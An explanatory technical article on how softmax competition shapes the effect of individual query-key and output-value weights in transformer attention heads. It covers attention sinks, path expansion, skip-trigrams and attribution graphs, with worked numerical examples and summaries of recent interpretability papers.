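# Softmax competition in attention and the effect of individual circuit weights

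## How an attention head reads earlier tokens

Most current language models are transformers, a neural-network design in which attention heads carry information from one place in a text to another. At each place, a head uses a function called the softmax to divide a fixed total of attention among the words so far, so giving more to one word leaves less for the others. This complicates mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal numbers, because the effect of one learned number inside a head depends on what else the text contains. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such a number, and about whether anyone can say what it does without specifying a context.

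### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In decoder-only models, such as GPT, the computation at each position can use information only from that position and earlier ones.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in an embedding matrix W_E. This vector starts a running sum at the token's position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds its output back in. A layer contains several attention heads and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. The final vector at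 each position is therefore the original embedding plus the output of every head and MLP at that position.

The model multiplies that final vector by an unembedding matrix W_U to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to be predicted. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same answer as multiplying each term and then adding, so every logit is also a sum with one term for each component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) builds several of the standard measurement techniques on this fact.

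### The head equation

Take one destination position i, where the head will write its output, and the source positions k from which it can draw: every position up to and including i. Write x_i and x_k for the residual stream at those positions just before the head's layer. The head has four matrices of learned parameters, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. With the first two it computes a query vector W_Q x_i at the destination and a key vector W_K x_k at each source. The attention score for source k is the dot product of query and key, scaled down by the square root of their length d:

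s_k = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_k) / √d

The scaling dates from the original transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which offers a tentative reason for it: dot products of long vectors grow large and push the softmax into a region where its gradients, the signals that drive training, almost vanish. The softmax then exponentiates every score and divides by the total:

A_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

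A_k is the attention probability of source k. The A_k are positive and sum to one, so the scores compete. All of a head's attention probabilities on one input make up its attention pattern.

The other two matrices determine what the head moves. W_V turns the residual stream at the source into a short value vector, and W_O turns that back into a vector of the residual stream's full width. Let v_k = W_O W_V x_k. This is what the head would write at the destination if it put all of its attention on source k. What it actually writes is

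output = Σ_k A_k v_k

or an average of the v_k in which the attention probabilities set the shares. Notation differs a little between papers. Elhage and colleagues use v for the value vector before W_O acts on it, while some later work uses it for the effect on the logits after W_U. The equation has the same form in each case, because W_O and W_U are fixed matrices that multiply every term alike.

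The word "weight" has two meanings here, which causes confusion. Ferrando and colleagues, like many others, call the softmax outputs "attention weights", and the 2017 paper calls them weights on the values. But a learned parameter, such as an entry of W_Q or W_O, is also called a weight, and it stays the same for every input, while A_k changes with the input. Below, "weight" always means a parameter or a product of parameters, and "attention probability" means a softmax output. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) calls attention scores "attention logits", which can be confused with the logits over the vocabulary.

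A layer runs many heads in parallel. "Attention Is All You Need" describes joining the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into blocks, one per head, and having each head add its own output to the residual stream. So one can study a head's output on its own, although its inputs still depend on what earlier layers wrote.

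### Where to attend and what to copy

W_Q and W_K always appear together, as do W_V and W_O, so Elhage and colleagues multiply each pair into a single matrix. The QK circuit, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, sets the attention scores. The OV circuit, W_OV = W_O W_V, sets what an attended token contributes. Two destinations that give the same source the same attention probability receive the same vector from it, even if their queries differ.

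*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines how a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 processes rhyming verse. At the word "gleam", the head attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in the text. In the QK circuit, the largest contribution to the score pairs an "ea" sound at a line's end, detected at the destination, with a line break after an "ee" sound, detected at the source. The OV circuit takes the line break at the source and raises the prediction of a line break at the destination, so all of the sensitivity to rhyme is in the QK circuit.

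A QK or OV circuit is a pair of matrices inside one head. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), like much of the field, uses "circuit" more broadly to mean a small subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that is responsible for some behaviour.

### Which parts are linear

A function is linear if multiplying its input by any number multiplies its output by the same number, and if the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of the separate outputs. The OV circuit is linear. The whole head is also linear when its attention pattern (the A_k values) is held fixed, because its output is then a sum of source vectors, each multiplied by a constant matrix.

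The attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the residual stream at either the destination or the source while the other stays fixed. If the destination vector is a sum of three parts and the source vector a sum of four, the score is therefore a sum of twelve products, one for each pairing. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split the score this way using features, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to some recognisable property of the text. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". In the heads they examined, a "Mary" feature at the destination paired with a "token after 'Mary'" feature at the source, and a "name of aunt or uncle" feature separately paired with its counterpart. The cross pairings contributed little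 to the score.

The softmax is neither linear nor bilinear. With two source positions and scores of 2 and 0, the attention probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Doubling both scores changes the probabilities to about 0.98 and 0.02. A score is exactly the sum of twelve products, one for each pairing, but an attention probability has no corresponding split into twelve parts.

Real models differ from this description in some ways. Most apply layer normalisation before each head, which rescales the residual stream by its own spread. Elhage and colleagues treat this rescaling as a variable factor on each term and absorb the rest of layer normalisation into the neighbouring matrices. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make the query and key matrices depend on position, so a score reflects positional information that is absent from the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues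 think the pairwise expansion extends to that case. MLPs are a larger obstacle because their neurons apply their own nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis, partly to isolate the new problems that attention heads pose and partly because they had made much less progress in understanding MLPs.

### Paths and virtual weights

A path is one route from an input token to an output. Suppose a model with one layer, one attention head and no MLP must predict the next token of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The simplest path runs from the final "Aunt" down the residual stream to the logits, bypassing the head. Another path starts at the earlier "Sally". The embedding matrix turns "Sally" into a vector, the head's OV circuit carries that vector to the final position, and the unembedding matrix converts it into an effect on every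 logit, including the one for "Sally".

Multiplying the matrices along this second route gives W_U W_OV W_E, a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry from "Sally" to "Sally" is a virtual weight, which is the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another, found by multiplying the matrices between them. If this virtual weight is 5 and the head gives "Sally" an attention probability of 0.6, the path adds 3 to the "Sally" logit. In another text, with an attention probability of 0.1, the same virtual weight adds 0.5.

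The QK circuit has virtual weights too. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) writes out both tables for a small model. The second, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the amount that each pair of destination and source tokens adds to the attention score. Its entry for "Aunt" and "Sally" helps determine whether the head attends to "Sally", but doesn't add directly to any logit.

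The number of paths to the logits grows with depth. If two successive layers have one head each and both attention patterns are held fixed, the logits are a sum of four terms, one for each path: the direct path, the path through only the first head, the path through only the second, and the path through both. An earlier head's output can also feed into a later head's queries or keys. This changes where the later head attends, so the effect on the logits passes through that head's softmax.

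In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with four heads and about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a more interpretable stand-in, plus a correction for the stand-in's errors, and multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave roughly 331 million virtual weights. Nearly a third of these, about 105 million, belong to the QK circuits, because each head needs an entry for every pairing of 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) with 5,120 others. All the virtual weights derive from the same 2.9 million parameters, through a residual stream 256 numbers wide. Training therefore never sets one virtual weight independently of the others, and removing a single one does not correspond to any edit of the original matrices.

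### From logits to predictions

A second softmax, at the end of the model, runs over the vocabulary instead of source positions and turns the logits into next-token probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes none of these probabilities, so a logit has no meaningful size on its own, and researchers often report the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens. The path adds 3 to the logit of "Sally", which multiplies its odds by about 20 against any token whose logit the path leaves unchanged. This raises the probability of "Sally" a lot if it was about 50% beforehand, but very little if it was already close to 100%.

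In this one-layer model, a weight in the QK circuit affects the prediction through both the softmax over attention scores and the softmax over the vocabulary, while a weight in the OV circuit affects it only through the softmax over the vocabulary.

### Attribution and ablation

An attribution divides a result into shares and assigns each share to a token, a component or a path, without changing the model's computation. For a token at source k that acts through a head on one logit, Ferrando and colleagues calculate the share as the attention probability A_k multiplied by the effect of v_k on that logit. This calculation produced the 3 for "Sally". These shares describe the actual run and treat A_k as given.

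An ablation removes part of a model's computation and recomputes the result. The experimenter replaces the removed part with zero, its average value over other inputs, or its value on one other input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros, like random noise, may push a model into internal states it would not normally reach, so that the damage reveals little about what the component usually does. Everything downstream also reacts to the removal, and the measured change includes those reactions unless the experimenter blocks them. Researchers ablate whole heads and layers, single contributions to a score, and single virtual weights. They may measure the change in a logit, a probability, or the loss (the model's average error at predicting the next token).

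For the "Sally" path, deleting the term A_k v_k from the head's output and leaving the rest of the sum unchanged lowers the "Sally" logit by 3, the same share that the attribution assigned to it. The two methods no longer agree if the experimenter instead deletes the QK virtual weight that raised the score of "Sally", because the head then redistributes its attention and the change in the logit depends on what every other source position contributes.

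## How changing one attention score changes all the others

Suppose an experimenter deletes a QK virtual weight that adds 2 to the attention score of "Sally". The effect on the head's output depends on the size of that contribution and on three quantities that are not properties of the deleted weight: the attention probability "Sally" had before the deletion, the vector "Sally" carries, and the average vector the other positions carry.

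### Differences between scores

Divide the attention probability of one source by that of another. Both have the same denominator, which cancels:

A_k / A_j = exp(s_k) / exp(s_j) = exp(s_k − s_j)

The ratio of the attention two sources receive depends only on the difference between their scores. If source k scores 2 higher than source j, it gets about 7.4 times as much attention, whatever else is in the text. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so the attention pattern stays the same.

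A contribution that adds the same amount to every source's score at a given destination therefore has no effect, because the softmax cancels it. For example, a QK virtual weight that adds 2 to every source position has no effect, even if it looks large in the table. The same is true of a key bias, a learned constant vector that some models add to every key, provided the model doesn't use rotary position embeddings. A query bias can change the attention pattern, because its dot product with the key varies from source to source.

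Changing only s_k leaves the ratios among the other sources' attention probabilities unchanged, because those ratios don't involve s_k. If s_k rises, every other probability shrinks by the same factor. Each of the other sources therefore loses attention in proportion to what it had, so a source with 0.3 loses three times as much as a source with 0.1, regardless of how similar their content is to that of source k.

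This makes it possible to treat all the competing positions as one. Let v_rest be the average of their vectors, with their attention probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Then

output = A_k v_k + (1 − A_k) v_rest

Changing s_k changes A_k but not v_rest, so for a change of any size,

change in output = (change in A_k) × (v_k − v_rest)

### The derivative of the output

The attention probability for source k is A_k = exp(s_k)/Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Raising s_k raises both the numerator and Z, so by the quotient rule, the derivative of A_k with respect to s_k is A_k − A_k², or A_k(1 − A_k). For any other source j, only Z changes, so the derivative of A_j with respect to s_k is −A_j A_k. These derivatives describe how the probabilities respond to a very small change in s_k, and they sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

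Multiplying each derivative by the vector its source carries, and adding, gives the effect on the output:

d(output)/ds_k = A_k v_k − A_k Σ_j A_j v_j = A_k (v_k − v_mean)

Here v_mean is Σ_j A_j v_j, the head's current output. This sum includes source k's own term, A_k v_k, so v_k − v_mean equals (1 − A_k)(v_k − v_rest), where v_rest is the attention-weighted average of the other sources' values.

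If "Sally" has an attention probability of 0.6 and an effect of 5 on the "Sally" logit, it contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3 to that logit. If the other positions have no effect on the logit, v_mean is 3 and the derivative is 0.6 × (5 − 3) = 1.2. If every other position also holds "Sally" and has the same effect of 5, v_mean is 5 and the derivative is zero, because the average of identical vectors doesn't depend on the attention probabilities. If the other positions each have an effect of 7, v_mean is 5.8 and the derivative is −0.48, so increasing attention to "Sally" lowers the "Sally" logit. Attribution assigns "Sally" a contribution of 3 in all three cases.

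The same expression appears in work on training. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the gradient of the loss with respect to source k's score as A_k times the difference between source k's effect on the loss and the attention-weighted average effect. Gradient descent therefore raises the score of a source whose vector helps more than the head's current average and lowers the score of one that helps less, even if that vector is useful. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) use the difference between a source's value and the head's average to trace a prediction back through queries and keys.

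### Removing a contribution of any size

A derivative describes an infinitesimal change, whereas an ablation removes a whole contribution. Suppose some weight adds w to s_k, and let A be the attention probability of source k before the removal. Subtracting w multiplies exp(s_k) by e^(−w). That term makes up a fraction A of the denominator Z, so the new denominator is r times the old one, where

r = 1 − A(1 − e^(−w))

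The new attention probability of source k is A e^(−w) / r, and the probability of every competing position j changes from A_j to A_j / r. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives this closed form and uses it to score QK weights over a large body of text. Its derivation omits the scaling of attention scores for brevity, so w must be the contribution after division by √d.

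The result is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of source k against all its competitors together are A/(1 − A), and removing w multiplies them by e^(−w). For w = 2, this divides the odds by about 7.4. How far the probability itself falls depends on where it started. The usual shortcut is a first-order estimate, which multiplies w by the derivative A(1 − A):

| Attention probability before | After removing w = 2 | True fall | First-order estimate |
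|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.931 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.381 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.0086 | 0.020 |

The estimate is the same in the top and bottom rows because A(1 − A) has the same value at 0.99 and 0.01, but the true falls differ about sevenfold. At 0.01, the estimated fall is twice the source's entire probability.

As a score rises and its competitors stay fixed, its attention probability follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steepest at a probability of 0.5. The derivative gives only the slope at the starting point. Lowering the score by 2 from a probability of 0.99 moves towards the steep part of the curve, so the derivative underestimates the drop. From 0.01, the same change moves further along the flat part, so the derivative overestimates it. The size of the effect also depends on direction. At 0.01, lowering the score by 2 reduces the source's probability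 by 0.0086, while raising the score by 2 increases the probability by 0.059.

The softmax is saturated when one attention probability is close to 1 and small changes to the scores barely alter the pattern. All the derivatives are then small, including those for scores that maintain the pattern. For example, removing a contribution of 6 from the score of a source with probability 0.99 lowers that probability to about 0.20. This is a drop of 0.79, but the first-order estimate is 0.06. Gradient-based attribution methods can therefore miss such a score, a weakness that Jantsch and colleagues note for raw gradients in general.

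The output falls by the drop in attention probability times v_k − v_rest. If "Sally" starts at 0.6 and w = 2, its attention probability drops to 0.169, a fall of 0.431. With v_k = 5, the "Sally" logit falls by about 2.2 if v_rest is 0, doesn't change if v_rest is 5, and rises by about 0.86 if v_rest is 7.

The formula covers only one source position, but a word that occurs several times in a text uses the same QK virtual weight at each occurrence, so deleting the weight lowers all of those scores together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats the occurrences as independent and states that this makes its expressions inexact. If the weight adds the same w to the score at each occurrence, replacing A with the sum of their attention probabilities gives the exact new sum.

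### Attention sinks as a standing competitor

In many heads, the other tokens in every text compete with an attention sink. This is a token, usually the first, that receives most of a head's attention when no other token scores highly. Many models begin each text with a special beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), which often becomes the sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. Other tokens can also be sinks, such as separators in the older language model BERT and patches of plain background in image models.

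A sink changes how strongly the other tokens compete. Suppose the sink has an attention probability of 0.98 and two content tokens have 0.01 each. Raising the score of one content token by 2 increases its probability to about 0.069. The sink and the other content token each lose about 6% of their probability, which is 0.059 for the sink and 0.0006 for the content token. Without a sink, if the two content tokens start at 0.5 each, the same change raises one to 0.881 and lowers the other by 0.381.

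The difference is clearest when both content tokens' scores rise by 2. With the sink, each token's attention weight rises to 0.066, almost as high as if only its own score had risen. Without the sink, the attention weights don't change, because every score has risen by the same amount. So raising one content token's score can have nearly the same effect whether or not another's also rises, as long as the sink still holds most of the attention.

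Once the content tokens outscore the sink, they compete mainly with each other. If both of their scores rise by 8, each gets 0.49 of the attention and the sink gets 0.016. Raising one content token's score by another 2 then takes 0.37 from the other. The same QK weight can therefore have almost no effect on attention to other content in one text and change it substantially in another.

The effect on the output also depends on the sink's vector. With a strong sink, v_rest is close to that vector. If the sink's vector is near zero, raising a content token's score adds roughly the gain in attention times v_k, and the other content tokens' vectors hardly matter. If the sink's vector is large, the head's output loses part of it whenever attention shifts from the sink to another token.

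Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, find both kinds of sink in image models, where the attention patterns look alike. They call the empty kind a "NOP", after the computer instruction that does nothing, and the other kind a "broadcast", because it sends the same content to many positions. They prove that a NOP sink has to be nearly empty. If a sink has an attention probability of at least 1 − ε and the head's output is no longer than δ, the length of the sink's vector is at most

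(δ + ε V_max) / (1 − ε)

where V_max is the length of the longest vector any source carries. The reason is that the other sources share at most ε of the attention, which limits how much of the sink's vector they can cancel. For a sink at 0.98 and an output of exactly zero, the bound is about 2% of V_max.

In DINOv2-G, a large image model, Fesser and colleagues measured the value vectors at sinks and how much the resulting updates varied across positions. One group, the NOP sinks, appeared mostly in early and middle layers and had values less than a fifth of the usual length. The other group, the broadcast sinks, appeared mostly in deeper layers, had values of normal length, and wrote nearly the same vector, up to scale, at every position. Replacing a NOP sink's value with zero did little, but giving it an ordinary value or removing attention to it disrupted the model's final representations.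 Removing a broadcast sink's contribution also affected the model. Image models like this one let every position attend to every other, so the proportions of the two types may differ in language models, where the function of sinks is also an open question. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one study that interprets the sink as a null position for when no token is worth attending to, and another that interprets it as a place to hold information the model will collect later.

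Researchers partly understand how a model gives its sink a high score. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the first-token sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting parts: a learned query bias, the first layer's MLP acting on the encoding of the token's position, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of them weakens, removes or relocates the sink. The query bias can help because it adds different amounts to different sources' scores, and it adds the same amounts at every destination, whatever token is there.

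### A proof that some tasks require a sink

The common explanation for empty sinks is that a softmax head's attention probabilities always sum to one, so the head can avoid writing anything only by attending to a token that contributes nothing to its output. Some heads in language models do seem to switch on and off this way. One head in Google's Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS, and one in Meta's Llama 2-7B is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

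Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves a version of this explanation for a simple task that resembles what these heads do. Each sequence starts with BOS and contains one trigger token at a random position. Every token except BOS carries random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not BOS, and at every other position it must output zero. Ran-Milo shows that if a one-layer softmax model has a small enough error on this task, then with high probability it puts nearly all of its attention on BOS at every position except the trigger.

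The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model is almost perfect, yet an ordinary token gets a substantial attention probability at some non-trigger position. The output there must be close to zero, which could happen if several large vectors cancelled out. But adding a source token to a softmax never raises the attention probabilities of the others, so Ran-Milo can reduce the problem to sequences of two or three tokens, where a large contribution cannot be cancelled out. The ordinary token's vector must therefore be nearly zero.

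The same must hold for a range of ordinary tokens, including two that differ noticeably in a single content coordinate. When each of these two comes just before a trigger, the correct averages differ, but the head carries almost nothing from either token. Its two outputs can differ only along the direction of the trigger's own vector, and we can choose the coordinate so that part of the required difference lies outside that direction. The model therefore makes a large error in at least one of the two cases, which contradicts the assumption that it was almost perfect.

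The theorem assumes that BOS carries no content and that the content of the other tokens is independent and drawn from a continuous distribution with bounded density. A real vocabulary is finite, so its embeddings don't literally follow such a distribution. The error is the worst case over all sequences and positions, which is stricter than the average error that training usually minimises. The theorem also assumes that the model has only attention layers, with no MLPs, and that multiple layers feed into one another without a residual stream. For several layers, the theorem shows only that at least one must have a sink at some non-trigger position.

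To test whether the softmax is responsible, Ran-Milo replaces it with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero, keeps positive scores unchanged, and divides by the number of positions so far, excluding BOS. The attention no longer has to sum to one, and changing one score doesn't affect the attention to any other source. Ran-Milo then constructs a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task perfectly with no attention on BOS. Its QK circuit gives a score of 1 when the destination is the trigger and the source is any token except BOS, and 0 otherwise. At the trigger, the head averages the non-BOS tokens so far. Everywhere else, all the attention is zero, so the output is too.

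Trained models behaved the same way. On sequences of 16 tokens, one-layer softmax models put almost all of their attention on BOS at every non-trigger position, while ReLU models reached comparable accuracy with almost no attention on BOS at those positions. Ran-Milo also trained models with several layers and heads, this time with residual connections. The softmax models again formed sinks, although at least one head in a model with four layers and four heads per layer did not. The ReLU versions of these models formed no sinks.

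These results don't establish that most sinks in language models exist for this reason, because a head might switch off in another way. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) considers one alternative, in which each position attends to itself. It also describes proofs that sinks are necessary for some other tasks, including some that involve counting tokens.

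### Why training concentrates attention

Training may produce a concentrated attention pattern even when the task allows many others. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study this in a model with only a set of scores, a softmax, and one vector for each source. Training adjusts the scores and vectors directly and simultaneously. The output only has to point in a fixed target direction, which an even average of the vectors could do as well as any single vector.

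The outcome follows from the derivative A_k(v_k − v_mean). A source whose vector is slightly better than average gets a higher score, and therefore more attention. Training also changes each vector in proportion to the attention on it, so this source's vector improves faster and moves further above the average, which raises its score again. Varre and colleagues prove that under logistic loss, the order of the sources never changes, the gaps between their vectors grow, and the attention probability of the best initial source approaches 1. Logistic loss is the two-class version of the loss used to train language models.

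With squared error the concentration is only partial, because the training signal stops once the output matches the target. With logistic loss, a larger output in the right direction always lowers the loss, so the signal fades slowly and its total keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of time. Varre and colleagues found no such concentration with sigmoid or ReLU attention, which process each score separately instead of comparing each source with an average.

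The mathematical analysis assumes continuous training with no randomness. For logistic loss, the scores start equal, but some vectors initially match the target better than others. For squared error, the vectors start at zero and the scores start unequal. In both cases, the training signal always points along one fixed direction. This may not hold in a real transformer, although experiments where it did not hold still showed concentration. Scores and vectors in a real head also cannot change independently, because they come from matrices that all positions share.

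Tests on full transformers support this. In two-layer models trained to continue a repeated pair of tokens, functions that keep attention positive and normalise it produced more sink heads than versions without normalisation. Varre and colleagues also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, matched in settings and computing power, and found that softmax heads put a clearly larger share of their attention on the highest-scoring token than sigmoid heads did. Heads this concentrated are often near the flat ends of the curve, where a first-order estimate can be several times too large or too small.

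Ran-Milo's theorem applies to a task that no softmax head can do accurately without a sink, while Varre and colleagues explain why attention also concentrates on tasks that don't require it. Both trace the effect to normalisation, so finding fewer sinks in ReLU or sigmoid models supports both and cannot show how much each contributes. Adding an output gate is a more informative comparison because it keeps the softmax but multiplies the head's output by a factor that can go to zero, so the head no longer needs a sink to write nothing. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to image models, the NOP sinks they could detect disappeared and broadcast sinks became more common. This suggests that the NOP sinks served to switch heads off, and that some of the remaining concentration has another cause.

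## The case for reading weights with the attention pattern held fixed

The softmax makes the effect of one QK weight depend on every competing position. On any given text, however, it produces one attention probability for each source, and given those probabilities the rest of the head is linear. Researchers who hold the attention pattern fixed therefore analyze the head in two steps. They first add up what each path contributes to the output under that pattern. They then explain why the head attended where it did by writing each attention score as a sum, which is possible because the score is bilinear. Both sums are exact, and the only step between them is the softmax, which has no learned parameters.

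### Path expansion

Elhage and colleagues begin with a model that has one attention layer and no MLP. Multiplying out its matrices turns the logits into a sum. At destination i,

logits = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_k A_k^h W_U W_OV^h W_E t_k

Here h runs over the heads and k over the sources, and t_k is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position k and 0 everywhere else. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term follows one path from a token to the logits. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can only help with facts about adjacent words, such as "Obama" often following "Barack".

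The expansion is exact because each A_k^h still contains the softmax. To justify treating the attention probabilities as constants, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice on the same text. The first run records the attention patterns. The second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. Both runs give the same logits, so the path contributions from the second run add up to the output of the first.

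In a two-layer model, the second layer's attention scores can also be expanded into a sum of terms. If the first layer has one head, the query and the key each have a direct part and a part that came through that head, so each score has four terms.

One of these terms explains induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier. Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". At "Sally", a first-layer head records that the previous token was "Aunt". A second-layer head at the final "Aunt" matches this record against its own token, attends to "Sally" and copies it. The match comes from the term that passes through the first-layer head on the key side. This explanation also holds the first layer's attention patterns fixed, so explaining a deep model this way means repeating the second step at every layer.

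### Skip-trigrams

In a one-layer model, two tables of virtual weights describe each head, a QK table of attention scores and an OV table of effects on the logits. Elhage and colleagues combine one entry from each into a skip-trigram, written "A ... B C". If A occurs earlier and the current token is B, the head changes the probability that C comes next. In "keep ... in mind", the QK entry makes "in" attend to "keep", and the OV entry from "keep" raises the logit of "mind".

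A skip-trigram includes no competing tokens. Elhage and colleagues describe the attention pattern as a function of the source and destination tokens, but concede in a footnote that technically "it is a function of all possible source tokens" up to the destination. They add that once the head has computed how much attention a source gets, that source's effect on the logits depends on nothing else.

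With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues looked at the largest. They found that most heads copy, which means they attend to tokens that could plausibly come next and raise the probability of those same tokens. Some heads specialise in names that the tokeniser handles inconsistently. For example, " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". At "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and predicts "alph".

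Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of each head's OV table to count copying heads without reading billions of entries. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying to a significant degree. They treat this as strong evidence but not proof, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them.

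The tables also predict mistakes. If one head raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", it must also raise "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". The destination token affects how much attention "keep" gets, but the vector scaled by that attention is the same at "in" as at "at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models. Competition from other tokens can shrink the contribution from "keep", but it can't change the ratio between that contribution's effects on the logits of "mind" and "bay".

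QK entries are harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues note that they aren't comparable between queries, and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them. This is because only the differences between a destination's scores matter, so an entry of 5 has no effect if every other source token also has 5 there. An entry can also be zero because another head already does the same job. A later counterexample challenges skip-trigrams more directly, and Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, has replied to it.

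### Why attribution graphs freeze attention

Token tables aren't enough for a full language model, where MLPs transform the information between attention layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the MLPs with a transcoder, a trained substitute made of features, of which only a small number are active at any position. They then draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the logits, and error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

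edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s → t) is a virtual weight that adds up all the linear paths between the two. Some of these paths stay in the residual stream, and others pass through the OV circuits of attention heads, scaled by the attention probabilities from the original run. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, before the feature applies its activation threshold.

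That sum requires a fixed pattern. Suppose a feature has activation a and direction f at source k, and k is not the destination. By the product rule, a small change in a affects the head's output in two ways:

d(output)/da = A_k W_OV f + A_k (ds_k/da)(v_k − v_mean)

The first term is the feature's effect through the OV circuit. The second is its effect through the score, which depends on what all the other sources carry. Freezing the pattern keeps the first term and drops the second. The remaining term involves only one source and one target, so contributions from different features add.

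How much a fixed pattern leaves out depends on the text. Suppose "Sally" has an attention probability of 0.6 and would add 5 to the "Sally" logit at full attention. One feature is responsible for all of that effect and for 2 of the position's attention score. With the pattern fixed, removing the feature lowers the logit by 3. If the other positions have no effect on that logit, the true drop is also 3, because "Sally" now adds nothing however much attention it gets. If the others would each add 7 at full attention, removing the feature shifts attention to them, and the logit goes from 5.80 to 5.82. The fixed-pattern figure of 3 is still what "Sally" contributed in the original run, but it doesn't predict what happens without the feature.

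Ameisen and colleagues give the model "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG)". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote their own first letter in the right place. "National" has almost no influence on the result. They suspect that it acts mainly on the attention patterns, which the graph leaves out. Their follow-up experiments, in which they suppress features and observe the effect, also keep the patterns at their original values, so they test the OV side of the graph but can't detect an effect that passes through a QK circuit.

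Freezing the attention pattern does little harm when the important step doesn't depend on where the model attends. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use graphs with frozen attention patterns to study whether Qwen-3 models choose a word before they reach it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to pick "a" or "an" before it can write "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are already active at "is", and they activate features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set features like these to zero, models did worse on examples that need "an". Multiplying the features by five on examples that models had got wrong greatly improved the results for "an". They state that their edges ignore effects on the attention patterns, but here the planning features and the prediction are at the same position, so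 the omission probably matters less. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also freezes the attention patterns in Gemma-3-4b-it, which handles images as well as text, so that every node is an exact sum of its inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues call their own graphs "essentially useless" for other prompts. For "Aunt Sally ... Aunt", the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the "Sally" logit. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word, which is the interesting question. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from the same team, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call this the core remaining problem in understanding attention.

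### Splitting a score into feature pairs

Kamath and colleagues supply the second step with a method they call QK attribution. They train a sparse autoencoder at each layer, a network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few active features. The sum also includes a constant bias b and an error e, which is whatever the features fail to capture. Substituting this sum for the residual stream at both positions gives

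s_k = (Σ_m a_m f_m + b + e_i)ᵀ W_QK (Σ_n c_n f_n + b + e_k) / √d

where a_m is the activation of feature m at the destination and c_n is the activation of feature n at the source. Multiplying out the brackets produces one term for each pair of features:

a_m c_n (f_mᵀ W_QK f_n) / √d

Each remaining term pairs a feature, a bias or an error on one side with a bias or an error on the other. The attention score is the sum of all the terms, which Kamath and colleagues list by size.

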